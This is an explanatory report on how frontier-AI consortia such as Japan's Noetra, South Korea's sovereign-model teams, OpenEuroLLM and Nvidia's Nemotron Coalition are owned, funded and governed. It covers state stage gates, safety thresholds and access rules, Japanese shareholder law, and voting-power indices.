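# Governance of frontier AI models built by industrial consortia: who sets safety thresholds and controls access

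## What an industrial AI consortium is and what it decides

An industrial AI consortium is a group of independent companies that jointly fund, staff or own the development of one AI model. It may be a company with dozens of shareholders or only a set of signed agreements between firms. The clearest current case is Japan's Noetra, which is owned by 44 companies and organisations and funded largely by the Japanese state. Similar groups exist in South Korea and Europe, and around the American chipmaker Nvidia. When one company builds a model alone, its management decides how much risk to accept and who gets access. Consortium members may disagree on both, so someone must have the authority to make the final decision.

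Consortium members rarely have equal influence. A core member has far more influence than most others because of its stake, staff or resources. A minority member holds a small stake and cannot pass or block a decision alone. Noetra's core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, which each took a stake of more than 10 percent at its founding, according to The Nation Thailand's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*.

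### Models, weights and the rules around them

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks, from answering customers to steering a robot arm. The developer trains it by feeding it huge amounts of text, images or sensor readings and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without asking the developer, and can even train away its safeguards.

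A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. A model loses that status as better ones appear, so some laws instead use training compute as the test, which is the amount of calculation used to train the model.

A safety threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which developers must add safeguards, delay release or stop. For instance, a developer might promise to withhold any model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Performance targets are also numbers on a test, but they are levels that developers try to reach. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that South Korea's government wants its national models to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones, but meeting that target does not trigger any safeguard.

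An access rule determines who may use the model or its weights, when, and on what terms. The Korean company LG has tried two. It published the weights of its K-EXAONE 2.0 model, but users complained that they could not try it because its roughly 750 billion parameters require several high-end processors, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. In November 2026 LG therefore opened the next version, K-EXAONE 2.5, through a free API, a service that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. Each user needs a key. Published weights give users more freedom, but an API reaches more people and lets the developer revoke a user's access.

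### Why companies pool money, chips, engineers and data

South Korea's government plans to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into a new frontier AI programme, and more than four-fifths of that will go on chips. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the processors that train and run models, and 800 billion won will go on training data. Participating companies must match the state's investment with private money.

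Renting chips is a risky alternative to buying them. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Rents for a newer chip, the B300, had risen by more than 60 percent since its introduction. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reported that rents had fallen by up to 40 percent at some cloud providers, though the dip may have been local or temporary. A manufacturer planning a five-year project can't base its budget on either figure, which is an argument for buying jointly.

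Even joint buying may not secure enough processors. Noetra is acquiring about 27,500 Rubin GPUs, but a researcher at the Mitsubishi Research Institute judged that fewer than 30,000 is far too few for a trillion-parameter "physical AI" model, one that controls robots and machines (孙, 2026, *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增*, a Chinese newspaper report). He said developers need processors for much besides the main training run, such as simulation and producing synthetic data.

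Skilled people are scarce too. According to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, Noetra's research organisation centres on engineers seconded from its core members, other investors and outside bodies such as Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. In South Korea, a lead developer recruits specialist partners instead. The Korea Times reported that teams there added partners in 3D AI, chips and training data ahead of an evaluation, and that LG's research arm brought in the infrastructure firm Elice in February 2026.

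Data may be the strongest reason for manufacturers to join a consortium. A model that controls machines has to learn from real machines, and factories hold that data. In the launch announcement, SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, called the data of Japanese industry a key source of competitive strength, and NEC's, Takayuki Morita, spoke of turning the country's physical data into value. These are promotional statements, and neither executive promised a particular data set. The worry behind them is more credible. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* reports that large Japanese firms increasingly rely on American and Chinese models, and that companies fear data such as a plant's operating status will end up on foreign servers.

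A consortium member can still build its own model. Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup participating in Noetra, is also developing a foundation model called Sawara, with a small version due in early 2027, according to Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*. A member with its own model to fall back on can more easily accept being overruled in the consortium, or leave it.

### Four legal forms

A consortium's legal form determines who can make commitments for the whole group and how a member can leave. The rules described below are the usual defaults, and founding documents can change nearly all of them.

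In a jointly owned company, the members hold shares, while the company itself owns assets and signs contracts through its directors and the officers they appoint. Holding shares, however many, does not authorize a member to sign for the company. Members influence the company by voting for directors and sometimes through reserved matters, which are decisions that a shareholders' agreement removes from ordinary majority vote. A member leaves by selling its shares, often only with the board's consent or after offering them to the other members first. The model weights normally stay with the company, unless a funder's contract gives ownership to someone else. Noetra is a jointly owned company, but its members announced nothing about votes or exit when they launched it.

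Separate firms can also work together under a contract, without creating a new company. Each firm then binds only itself, unless the agreement authorises a coordinator or lead firm to act for the rest. A firm can leave by giving the notice the contract requires, but it is harder to settle what happens to the data it has already supplied and the licences the others need to carry on. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models for Europe, joins 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres in this way. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it and the company AMD Silo AI co-leads it, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM first year progress and next steps*.

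South Korea's teams are likewise separate firms grouped around a lead developer, but there the state can remove a whole team at a stage gate, a scheduled review where a funder decides whether a project continues, changes or ends. In August 2026 the science ministry dropped Motif Technologies' team, although Motif's model scored highest of the four contenders on an international index. Low marks for usability appear to have been the reason, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

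The Korean consortium's form may soon change. At the end of September, the ministry said it had not decided whether to create a special purpose company (one set up for a single project). A plan to invest 4.7 trillion won as equity followed days later, and an equity investment requires a company that can issue shares.

A non-profit association has members and no shareholders. The members elect a board, which can legally commit the association, and large firms have no more votes than small ones unless the statutes provide otherwise. A member can leave simply by resigning, usually after a notice period, but takes none of the assets. OpenEuroLLM, Noetra, the Korean teams and Nvidia's group all use other legal forms.

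Industry bodies that only write standards or share safety practices, such as the Frontier Model Forum, are often set up as associations. They are not consortia in the sense used here. They can recommend safety thresholds, but they have no model to withhold, and members can ignore the advice unless a law or contract makes it binding. A consortium that builds a model has one set of weights, so a decision to release them applies to every member, including any that voted against it.

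The last form is a single developer with large investors, such as Anthropic, in which Amazon and Google have invested. The developer's own board makes the decisions that bind it, and the investors have whatever votes and consent rights they negotiated. An investor can leave by selling its shares if it finds a buyer, but many investors also supply chips or cloud computing under separate contracts, which can continue after the sale.

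Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition falls between this form and a contract among equals. Nvidia founded it in March with eight AI companies, including France's Mistral AI (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia and Mistral were to develop a base model together on Nvidia's cloud, while the other members would contribute data, evaluations and expertise and keep developing their own models. In the announcement, Nvidia reserves the release and timing of its products to its "sole discretion", but listed companies attach similar wording to many announcements, so it is weak evidence about the coalition's actual terms. Nvidia's control of the computers and the product name is better evidence that it can bind the group. Nvidia announced no exit terms, though a member that keeps its own models has little to lose by leaving.

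### Where the current consortia stand

Noetra began full-scale research in July 2026. It plans its first models in phases from the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and expects its own computing centre to start operating in June 2028. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that South Korea's project to develop a sovereign model, meaning one built and controlled at home, is down from five teams to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The government will choose two finalists in February 2027, according to the same report. OpenEuroLLM, a separate project from EuroLLM, had trained research models of 2 billion parameters by March 2026 and planned one of 8 billion, followed by a larger one (OpenEuroLLM, 2026). Its schedule put the first release of weights at 31 July, but this doesn't confirm that the release took place.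 The Nemotron Coalition has added new cybersecurity partners, and NVIDIA said on 1 December that the coalition's first model, Nemotron 4 Super, will come out in early 2027.

None of the four is near the frontier. On 2 December the highest-scoring Korean model, Upstage's Solar Pro 4, scored 14 out of 100 on the intelligence index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. SK Telecom's model scored 9 and LG's 8, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66. These figures come from IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, which relays a Korean report. In August Motif scored 47 on the index, against 61 to 63 for the leaders, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Both show a wide gap, which the ministry acknowledged in August when it talked of concentrating its limited budget on a single developer.

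LG's newest results are better. K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6 on an office automation test, almost level with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 74.9, and LG aims to reach frontier level by January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). But Flash is DeepSeek's lighter model, not its best.

Nvidia is probably the closest to the frontier. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reported that Nemotron 3 Ultra was the highest-scoring American model with open weights when it appeared in June. A smaller, later Nemotron only tied with Solar Pro 4 in December. Both are Nvidia's own models, and the coalition's first model has not yet been tested by outsiders. OpenEuroLLM is the furthest from the frontier, since its planned 8-billion-parameter model would be roughly a hundredth the size of K-EXAONE 2.0.

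For now, a threshold written for the most dangerous capabilities might not stop any of these groups from releasing anything. They would therefore give up little by agreeing on one early, but it is also easy to put off.

### Three separate decisions

Each member first decides, before and during training, which records to contribute and on what conditions. Once the model has trained on those records, the member cannot easily withdraw them, because they have shaped the model's weights and reliably removing their influence may require retraining.

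Setting a safety threshold involves picking the dangerous capability, choosing who tests for it, and giving somebody the authority to stop a release. Noetra's members say they will release models in stages, according to research progress and practical use. They did not name a capability level that would hold back a release, and neither did Nvidia when it founded its coalition. Launch announcements rarely include such detail, so private terms may exist. In December Nvidia also introduced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for harmful behaviour and insecure code. A score on such a test becomes a threshold only when somebody who controls the release commits to acting on it.

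The Nemotron Coalition decided the question of access at the outset by promising to open-source its model. LG can close its API at any time, but no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A consortium that plans to publish its weights therefore has to finish safety testing first.

Different companies in the same group may hold these powers. A Nemotron member decides which data to contribute, while Nvidia runs the computers and sets the release date. In a company like Noetra, a manufacturer could keep all its factory records in-house and still be outvoted on who gets the finished model.

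## Noetra: 44 shareholders, four core members and a state funder

Noetra's founders created it with a particular state contract in mind. On 24 March 2026 the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a Japanese state agency that funds industrial research, invited proposals for a home-grown foundation model for robots. On 12 April Jiji Press's *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* reported that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had set up a company to build such a model, and that the company planned to apply to NEDO. Applications closed ten days later.

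The company's original name translates as "Japan AI Foundation Model Development", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It was renamed Noetra before NEDO published its choice, and NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧* gives the old name in brackets under the new one.

### How NEDO chose Noetra

NEDO's terms suited a large alliance. Its call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), ruled out bids for only part of the work. Each applicant had to cover language, images, sound and physical space in a single plan, and add a research programme that included academic institutes in Japan and abroad. One proposal could request up to 383.4 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for the first year, out of a total programme budget of 387.3 billion for that year, which left little room for a second winner. NEDO also accepted companies too young to have three years of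 accounts, an exception that Noetra needed.

Six outside experts met on 3 June to judge the proposals. Akiko Murakami was the best placed to ask about safety, because she heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body that works on ways to test AI. She is also an executive at the insurer Sompo. Hitoshi Matsubara of Kyoto Tachibana University chaired the committee, and the other members were two AI professors, a McKinsey partner and an engineer from Microsoft Japan, according to NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」採択審査委員会委員一覧* (2026). None worked for a core member of Noetra, but Microsoft sells the kind of foreign AI service that the project is meant to make Japan less dependent on.

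NEDO asked applicants to name anyone with a conflict of interest and asked the experts to check for conflicts themselves. It held the review in private and refuses to answer questions about it, so outsiders cannot tell whether Murakami pressed Noetra on safety. An internal NEDO committee, not the experts, made the final decision.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which oversees NEDO, announced the funding on 30 June, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Noetra shares the project with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute. Noetra builds and supplies the models, while AIST leads research on theory, components and model design, according to NEDO's project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*.

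Full-scale research began on 16 July. The government launched the project as FRONTia at an event in Tokyo that day, where METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, described it as the work of a consortium led by Noetra and AIST, according to an event report by GENIAC (2026). GENIAC is the government's existing support programme for generative AI.

### Who owns it

Jiji's unnamed sources said only that each core member holds at least 10 percent. The exact shares are not public, so it is unclear whether the four together hold a majority. Stakes of 13 percent each would give them one, while stakes of 11 percent would total only 44 percent. The April figure may also be out of date, because several other firms were still negotiating to invest at the time. If Noetra issued new shares to them, the core members' percentages shrank.

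By July Noetra had 44 investors, according to its joint announcement with the four core members, which lists those four among the participants. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* reported that "a further 44" had joined the core members, which would make 48, but it almost certainly counted the four twice. If the core members still hold more than 40 percent between them, the other 40 investors own less than 1.5 percent each on average.

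The announcement names 42 of the participants, many of which compete with one another. Fanuc and Yaskawa both make industrial robots, and DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak all make machine tools. The list also includes three steelmakers, three big banks and three insurers. Neither NEDO nor METI is on it, which suggests that the state's influence comes through its contract rather than shares.

Some investors also receive state money for their own models. NEDO has chosen SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, to develop a model for two-armed robots on mass-production lines. It chose the telecoms company KDDI, whose research arm is a Noetra investor, for a model that controls mobile robots in retail logistics, and the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks for one that helps robots move around indoors. NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）実施予定先一覧* lists all three. These models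 are narrower than Noetra's and could one day build on it. They could also serve as a fallback, as Sawara could for Sakana AI.

### Who supplies the people and the computers

Noetra's president and chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, came from SoftBank, where he worked on large language models, but it is unclear whether he has left SoftBank. Asia Times described him as a senior executive officer there when the government announced the funding. The Next Web later wrote that he had left to run Noetra, so he may have resigned in between. If he still works at SoftBank, he has obligations both to Noetra and to one of its largest shareholders, which may also sell Noetra computing services.

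Noetra's technical leader comes from outside the four core members. Daisuke Okanohara, chief executive of Preferred Networks, leads model development, according to the company's *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). Preferred Networks has invested in Noetra and is lending it engineers from the team behind PLaMo, a language model the company built from scratch. This differs from the plan Nikkei Asia reported in April, as relayed by SiliconANGLE, in which SoftBank and NEC would develop the AI. Honda was to be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles, and Sony was interested in robotics and gaming hardware.

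Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in its first year. Yoshihisa Ijiri of its development strategy office said in July that it would first bring in and train a large group, then divide them among four departments. One would work on language models, another on models that combine text, images and sound, and a third on "world models", which predict how a physical scene will change. The fourth would do strategic research. GENIAC (2026) published his outline in August in a report on a project workshop.

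AIST's half of the project is less separate from Noetra than the division of labour suggests, because Okanohara and Ijiri each direct one of its five research areas. Two Carnegie Mellon University professors and an AIST researcher direct the other three. The overlap should help Noetra use new findings quickly, but it also makes AIST a poor candidate to review Noetra's models independently.

Noetra will train on other companies' machines for its first two years. The July announcement identifies these companies only as "Japan-based providers", but SoftBank is probably one of them, because its chief executive promised to supply AI infrastructure. Noetra's own centre will combine its Rubin GPUs with 13,750 of Nvidia's Vera processors. It will draw 140 megawatts and should be able to train models with a trillion parameters, according to Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national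 AI infrastructure*.

Jiji reported in June that manufacturers are to supply data for a better version of the model each year. Nobody has announced which companies will supply which data. A METI official told the July workshop that the ministry would also work with GENIAC to build data sets on friction and touch, which developers can't collect from the web.

### The public money and when it could stop

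Japan's government has set aside 387.3 billion yen for the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and has spoken of one trillion over five years. Nearly two-fifths of the total would come in the first year, leaving an average of about 150 billion a year for the other four. Noetra's own contract is probably worth slightly less than 387.3 billion, because NEDO capped each proposal at 383.4 billion.

The trillion yen is planned but not committed. NEDO asked applicants to estimate what they would need up to March 2031, but it treats those estimates as provisional and said its first contract would run only to March 2028. NEDO can raise or cut the budget, change the work or stop it. It may do so after a stage-gate review, but also because of a new government policy or a tighter national budget, even if Noetra has met every target.

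NEDO is paying Noetra to carry out research on its behalf, rather than subsidizing a project that belongs to the company. NEDO keeps the intellectual property in the models and most of the equipment. It owns anything bought or made for the work that costs at least 500,000 yen (about $3,100) and has a useful life of a year or more, with exceptions for public institutes such as AIST. NEDO and Noetra are to agree during the project on what happens to the equipment afterwards.

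The project's basic plan, NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, gives two reasons for this form. Foreign export controls could determine whether a general-purpose Japanese model has a market, and a competitive model needs so many GPUs that no Japanese company could easily pay for them alone.

Noetra's roadmap and NEDO's timetable line up except in 2028:

| Date | Noetra's plan | NEDO's timetable |
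|---|---|---|
| By March 2027 | First reasoning model, with advanced Japanese | First stage gate |
| April 2027 | Construction of the computing centre begins | |
| March 2028 | | First contract ends |
| June 2028 | Computing centre opens | |
| By March 2029 | Model that handles text, images, video and audio | Interim target |
| By March 2031 | Model that understands physical space and materials | Final target; project ends |

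Noetra will therefore be about a year into construction when its first contract expires, three months before the centre opens. A refusal to renew at that point would be awkward for both sides. Noetra has not explained how it will pay for the centre. If it buys the chips with commission money, NEDO will own them and could in principle assign them to somebody else. But NEDO would also have a strong reason to keep the project going, because it would own thousands of chips in an unfinished building.

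### The chain of command above Noetra

The basic plan puts three bodies above the project. METI organises a governing board, and NEDO sets and revises the project's targets in light of the board's conclusions. A technical committee, which NEDO convenes when it sees a need, advises on whether Noetra's plans and staffing are good enough to reach those targets. Outside experts run the stage gate, which can end the project. A project manager on NEDO's staff oversees the work day to day.

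NEDO's documents provide for one gate review each fiscal year. METI described a tighter schedule on 13 April in its *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026). Officials and experts would check progress every quarter, and there would be a gate review every half-year, one to approve the following year's budget request and the other to approve payment. The two schedules are consistent if NEDO counts the two half-yearly reviews as one annual review, but METI presented its schedule only as an outline.

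Tying the gate to the budget gives the experts real power, since Noetra has no product to sell yet. They can also use the gate to change the project's direction without ending it. METI says it wants to correct course quickly as the technology changes, and a consortium that depends on state money each year will find it hard to refuse those changes.

The state also has some say over what Noetra tells the public. Under the call for proposals, the winner must consult NEDO and METI on how it publicises interim results, and must send them progress reports between gates. NEDO also asked each applicant whether it was willing to lend staff to the agency. If Noetra or its members lend staff, employees of companies that NEDO supervises could work for the agency, although NEDO might well assign them to other projects.

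### What the stage gate measures

The gate is mainly a test of the model's performance. The experts assess the version whose weights Noetra offers to Japanese developers, taking into account technical progress in Japan and elsewhere. NEDO expects to use established tests of general knowledge, logical reasoning and reasoning across several kinds of data. It concedes that there is no settled test yet for models that combine text, images and sound, so it will review its choice of tests every year with METI's governing board.

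In April, METI left the first year's pass mark to the committee that would select the winner, and the pass mark for the year ending in March 2029 to the governing board and the stage-gate experts. Murakami and her five colleagues were thus supposed to decide both whether Noetra should get the contract and what it then had to score. The first goal looks modest, because METI wants the initial model to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use, and to add skills for robots and factories later.

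METI also wants Noetra to provide the weights of at least one model every fiscal year, and it expects the project's joint research to produce 30 papers at leading AI conferences in the first year. It will record how much private money the participants invest but has set no target. By the year ending in March 2031, it wants Noetra's model to be used by at least 80 percent of the Japanese companies that are putting AI into robots and machines with a certain level of state support. They could use it directly as a base for their own models or as a source of synthetic training data.

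That last target is easier to meet than it sounds, because it counts only companies that the state supports. METI could come closer to it by steering support towards companies that already use the model. Under the yearly release target, Noetra gets credit for releasing a model on time but none for holding one back, and METI's list has no safety measure to balance this. Ijiri mentioned safety features among Noetra's development aims in July, but GENIAC's report of his talk gives no details.

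### What Noetra has not made public

Noetra's launch announcement names its chief executive but no other member of its board. Neither the announcement nor NEDO's published papers on the project include articles of association (the company's basic rules), a shareholders' agreement or a safety policy. METI and NEDO set up the governing board and the stage gate without saying who would sit on them. At the July workshop, a METI official promised transparency, though he was talking about how the ministry would manage the research.

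Some of this is public. Japanese companies have to enter their directors and any special classes of shares in a public register, and anyone can buy an extract. The register doesn't list shareholders or include private agreements between them, where companies usually put vetoes and exit terms.

NEDO must know more, because one of its selection criteria was whether an applicant had made clear who makes decisions and who reports to whom when staff come from many organisations. Noetra won, so it presumably gave a satisfactory answer, but NEDO does not publish applications. METI intends to release the results of each stage gate with confidential material removed, and the first is due by March 2027.

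## How shares, board seats and supplied resources become control

Noetra's shareholders' agreement is private, but the law underlying it is public. Most Japanese joint ventures are stock companies, according to Chambers' *Joint Ventures 2025* (2025), and the Companies Act determines voting power unless the members agree otherwise. The Act offers small investors little, according to Bohrer and Hamada's *Protecting the Rights of Minority Shareholders in Privately-Owned Japanese Companies*, because a shareholder without a controlling interest normally cannot appoint directors or influence a shareholders' vote. Most of Noetra's 44 shareholders are in that position.

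In a hypothetical consortium, four core members hold 15 percent each, forty minority members hold 1 percent each, and every share carries one vote. Noetra's percentages are not public and may be quite different.

### Ordinary and special resolutions

By default, an ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes present at a shareholders' meeting, and holders of more than half of all votes must attend (Article 309 of the Act, which the government publishes in English on Japanese Law Translation). Shareholders approve the accounts by ordinary resolution. The four core members together have 60 percent and can pass any ordinary resolution on their own. Three of them have 45 percent and need six minority members to vote with them.

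Shareholders must pass a special resolution, which needs two-thirds of the votes present, to change the articles of association, merge or dissolve the company and, in most joint ventures, issue new shares. Shareholders with more than a third of those votes can therefore block these changes. If everybody attends, blocking takes 34 votes. Three core members have enough on their own, and two need four minority members to join them. Without any core member, 34 of the forty minority members would have to vote the same way.

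Attendance matters because, by law, only the votes present count. If ten minority members are absent, the core members hold 60 of the remaining 90 votes, exactly two-thirds, and can rewrite the articles by themselves. A small shareholder that never attends meetings, even by proxy, gives up much of its protection.

A few decisions also depend on how many shareholders agree, regardless of how many shares each holds. A company with only one class of shares can start restricting share transfers only if at least half of its shareholders agree and together hold two-thirds of the votes. The four core members would need 18 minority members to agree with them. To give individual shareholders different voting or dividend rights, the Act requires a majority of all shareholders and three-quarters of all votes, so the core members would need 19.

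Even a shareholder with 1 percent can put an item on the agenda of a shareholders' meeting, or ask a court to appoint an inspector to check how the company called the meeting and took the votes. Three minority members together can demand a meeting and, if the directors stall, call it themselves with a court's permission. But when a company has a board, shareholders can decide only the matters that the Act or the articles assign to them. A minority member that wanted a vote on a safety threshold would probably have to propose writing it into the articles, which takes two-thirds of the votes.

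### Who fills the board

By default, the directors decide whether to release a model. Each has one vote, and a decision needs a majority of those present. The board may not leave important business decisions to a single director, and publishing the weights of the company's main model would probably count as an important decision.

Shareholders elect directors by simple majority, so the four core members could fill every seat. The Act offers minority members one remedy, cumulative voting, which any shareholder can request before a meeting that will elect two or more directors, unless the articles exclude it. Each share then carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and its owner can give them all to one candidate. If nine seats were open, eleven minority members could give one candidate 99 votes. The other shareholders would have 801 votes, enough to give nine candidates only 89 each,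 so the minority's candidate would win a seat.

Joint-venture partners usually agree to nominate directors in proportion to their stakes, according to Chambers. This works well with three partners but badly with 44, because a 1 percent stake is worth only about a tenth of a seat on a board of nine. The 40 minority members would have to agree on three or four directors to represent them all. A member without a seat can ask for an observer on the board, regular reports and the right to audit the books.

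The security of a board seat also depends on the rule that created it. Shareholders can dismiss an ordinary director at any time by majority vote, though the company may owe damages to a director dismissed without good reason. Removing a director elected by cumulative voting takes a two-thirds vote.

Directors owe their duties to the company, whoever nominated them. A director with a special interest in a decision may not vote on it. If Noetra's board voted on a computing contract with SoftBank, a director who was also SoftBank's legal representative would probably have to abstain, but it is less clear that an ordinary SoftBank employee would. Chambers describes a "seemingly persuasive" view among lawyers that a director may put the nominating member first if all the partners have agreed, which in a company like Noetra means 44 signatures. The Act presumes that a director who loses a vote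 on safety agreed with the decision unless the minutes record the director's objection.

### Reserved matters and deadlock

Minority members usually protect themselves through reserved matters, which are decisions that need their consent even when the majority has enough votes to pass them. Chambers lists the typical ones: new shares, mergers, changes to the articles or other important internal rules, deals with a member or its affiliates, and winding up the company. The list does not include product releases. A change to a safety policy might count as a change to important internal rules, but only if the consortium had already adopted a policy. The right to consent to deals with members may be more useful, since it covers contracts for computing, data and staff.

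How the members set up a veto affects how strong it is. They can attach it to a special class of shares, so that any decision it covers needs a separate vote by the holders of that class. Or they can put it in a shareholders' agreement, which binds only those who sign it. A class of shares can also carry the right to elect its own directors.

The traditional view is that a shareholder who votes in breach of such an agreement owes only damages. In January 2020, the Tokyo High Court accepted that a court could also order a shareholder to vote as promised. It said that a court could cancel a resolution passed in breach, but only if every shareholder had signed the agreement. In a company with 44 shareholders, a court could not cancel the resolution if even one had not signed. The court did not enforce the agreement in that case, and lawyers at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, writing in the same Chambers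 guide, advise against drafting agreements on the assumption that a court would enforce them.

A veto also preserves the status quo. One cautious member can hold a model back if release requires unanimous consent, but a rule that requires unanimous consent for withdrawal lets a member with a profitable product keep the model running after the others have found a danger.

Vetoes make deadlock more likely, so many agreements set out how to resolve it. The members' delegates negotiate for a fixed period, then pass the dispute to senior executives. If the executives can't agree, some agreements let a member sell its shares to the others, buy the others out or dissolve the company. A right to buy the others out favours the member with the most cash, which is unlikely to be a startup.

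Courts read deadlock clauses narrowly. In April 2024 the Tokyo High Court refused to let a shareholder end an agreement over a deadlocked shareholders' meeting, because the agreement allowed this only when the board was deadlocked. A consortium's agreement needs to cover both bodies, since the directors may agree on a release while the shareholders are deadlocked over funding it.

### Counting the votes that matter

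A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. *De Facto Control* (Geronimo, 2017) gives an example from a study of foreign ownership limits in the Philippines. Three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes, and a resolution needs 51 percent. The largest shareholder needs the support of either of the other two, who can't pass a resolution without it because they hold only 50 percent together. The shareholder with 1 percent therefore has the same power as the one with 49.

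The Banzhaf index measures this. Of all the ways the other members could vote, a member's raw index is the share in which a proposal passes only if that member votes yes. This is the chance that the member's vote decides the outcome if each of the others votes by tossing a coin. In Geronimo's example, it is 75 percent for the largest shareholder and 25 percent for each of the others. These figures add up to 125 percent, so analysts often divide each by the sum, which gives a normalised index of 60, 20 and 20 percent.

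The invented consortium has 43 other members to consider for each calculation, which makes almost nine trillion combinations, but only a few patterns matter. Take an ordinary resolution, which needs 51 votes if everybody attends. A core member's 15 votes decide the result when the others have cast between 36 and 50 in favour. In practice this happens in one of two ways:

- One of the other three core members votes yes, and so do at least 21 minority members.
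- Two of the other three vote yes, and so do at most 20 minority members.

If each member votes by coin toss, the chance that exactly one of the other three core members votes yes is 3/8, and the chance that exactly two do is also 3/8. One of these splits lets the remaining core member decide the result when the minority vote is at least 21, and the other does when it is at most 20. That member's chance of deciding the result is therefore 3/8, or 0.375.

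A minority member decides the result only when the others have cast exactly 50 votes in favour. In almost all such cases, the core members have split two against two (a chance of 3/8) and exactly 20 of the other 39 minority members have voted yes (a chance of about 0.125). The chance of both happening is about 0.047.

Four times 0.375 plus forty times 0.047 is 3.38. Dividing by that sum gives a normalised index of 11.1 percent for each core member and 1.4 percent for each minority member. The same method gives the figures for a special resolution:

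| | Each core member | Each minority member | All 40 minority members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 15% | 1% | 40% |
| Banzhaf index, ordinary resolution | 11.1% | 1.4% | 55.6% |
| Banzhaf index, special resolution | 10.5% | 1.5% | 58.1% |
| Shapley–Shubik index, ordinary resolution | 15.5% | 0.95% | 38.1% |
| Banzhaf index, ordinary resolution, core members vote as a bloc | 100% for the bloc | 0% | 0% |

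On the Banzhaf index, the minority members have more power than their shares suggest, and together they have more than half of it, because they act almost like a fifth core member. Three or four core members who agree nearly always win, but the minority members break the tie when the core splits evenly.

If the four agree to vote together, the ties disappear. The bloc has 60 votes and wins every ordinary resolution, so no minority member can change the result. The minority members' power falls from 55.6 percent to zero without any shares being bought or sold. A bloc of three would have nearly the same effect, because the fourth core member would need the support of 36 of the 40 minority members to defeat it.

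Special resolutions give the minority members slightly more influence. If everyone attends, a bloc of four needs the votes of seven minority members to pass one, but it can choose which seven. It could offer them early access to the model or a supply contract and ignore the other 33.

Shareholders can form a bloc without a written pact. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that shareholders without a majority can extend their influence through chains of ownership. In the invented consortium, three core members could control every ordinary resolution if they also controlled six of the minority members.

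These numbers depend heavily on treating votes as coin tosses. In the Shapley–Shubik index, the best-known alternative, members join a coalition in random order, and a member's power is the probability that its arrival creates the majority. By this measure, each minority member has slightly less power than its share of the votes. The results differ because coin tosses make an even split among forty members fairly common, while the Shapley–Shubik index allows for questions on which most members lean the same way. Companies from the same few industries probably lean the same way on many questions, so 1.4 percent is likely too high.

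Such indices had not been widely accepted for measuring shareholders' power, partly because of conceptual problems, according to *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009). Any model of control also has to account for shareholders who form voting blocs. The indices are more useful for checking a draft agreement than for predicting votes. If a minority member's index falls to zero under a plausible bloc, its votes will not protect it, and it should negotiate a veto before it invests.

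Bohrer and Hamada's claim describes voting accurately when the core members vote together, but less accurately when they compete, as Sony and Honda might over which robots the model should suit first.

### Control that no share register shows

Consortium members cannot list all of a model's future capabilities before training it, so no contract can cover everything the model might do. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power they called residual control rights. In 1990 Hart and John Moore added that an owner also gains power over people who need the asset for their work, because the owner can shut them out.

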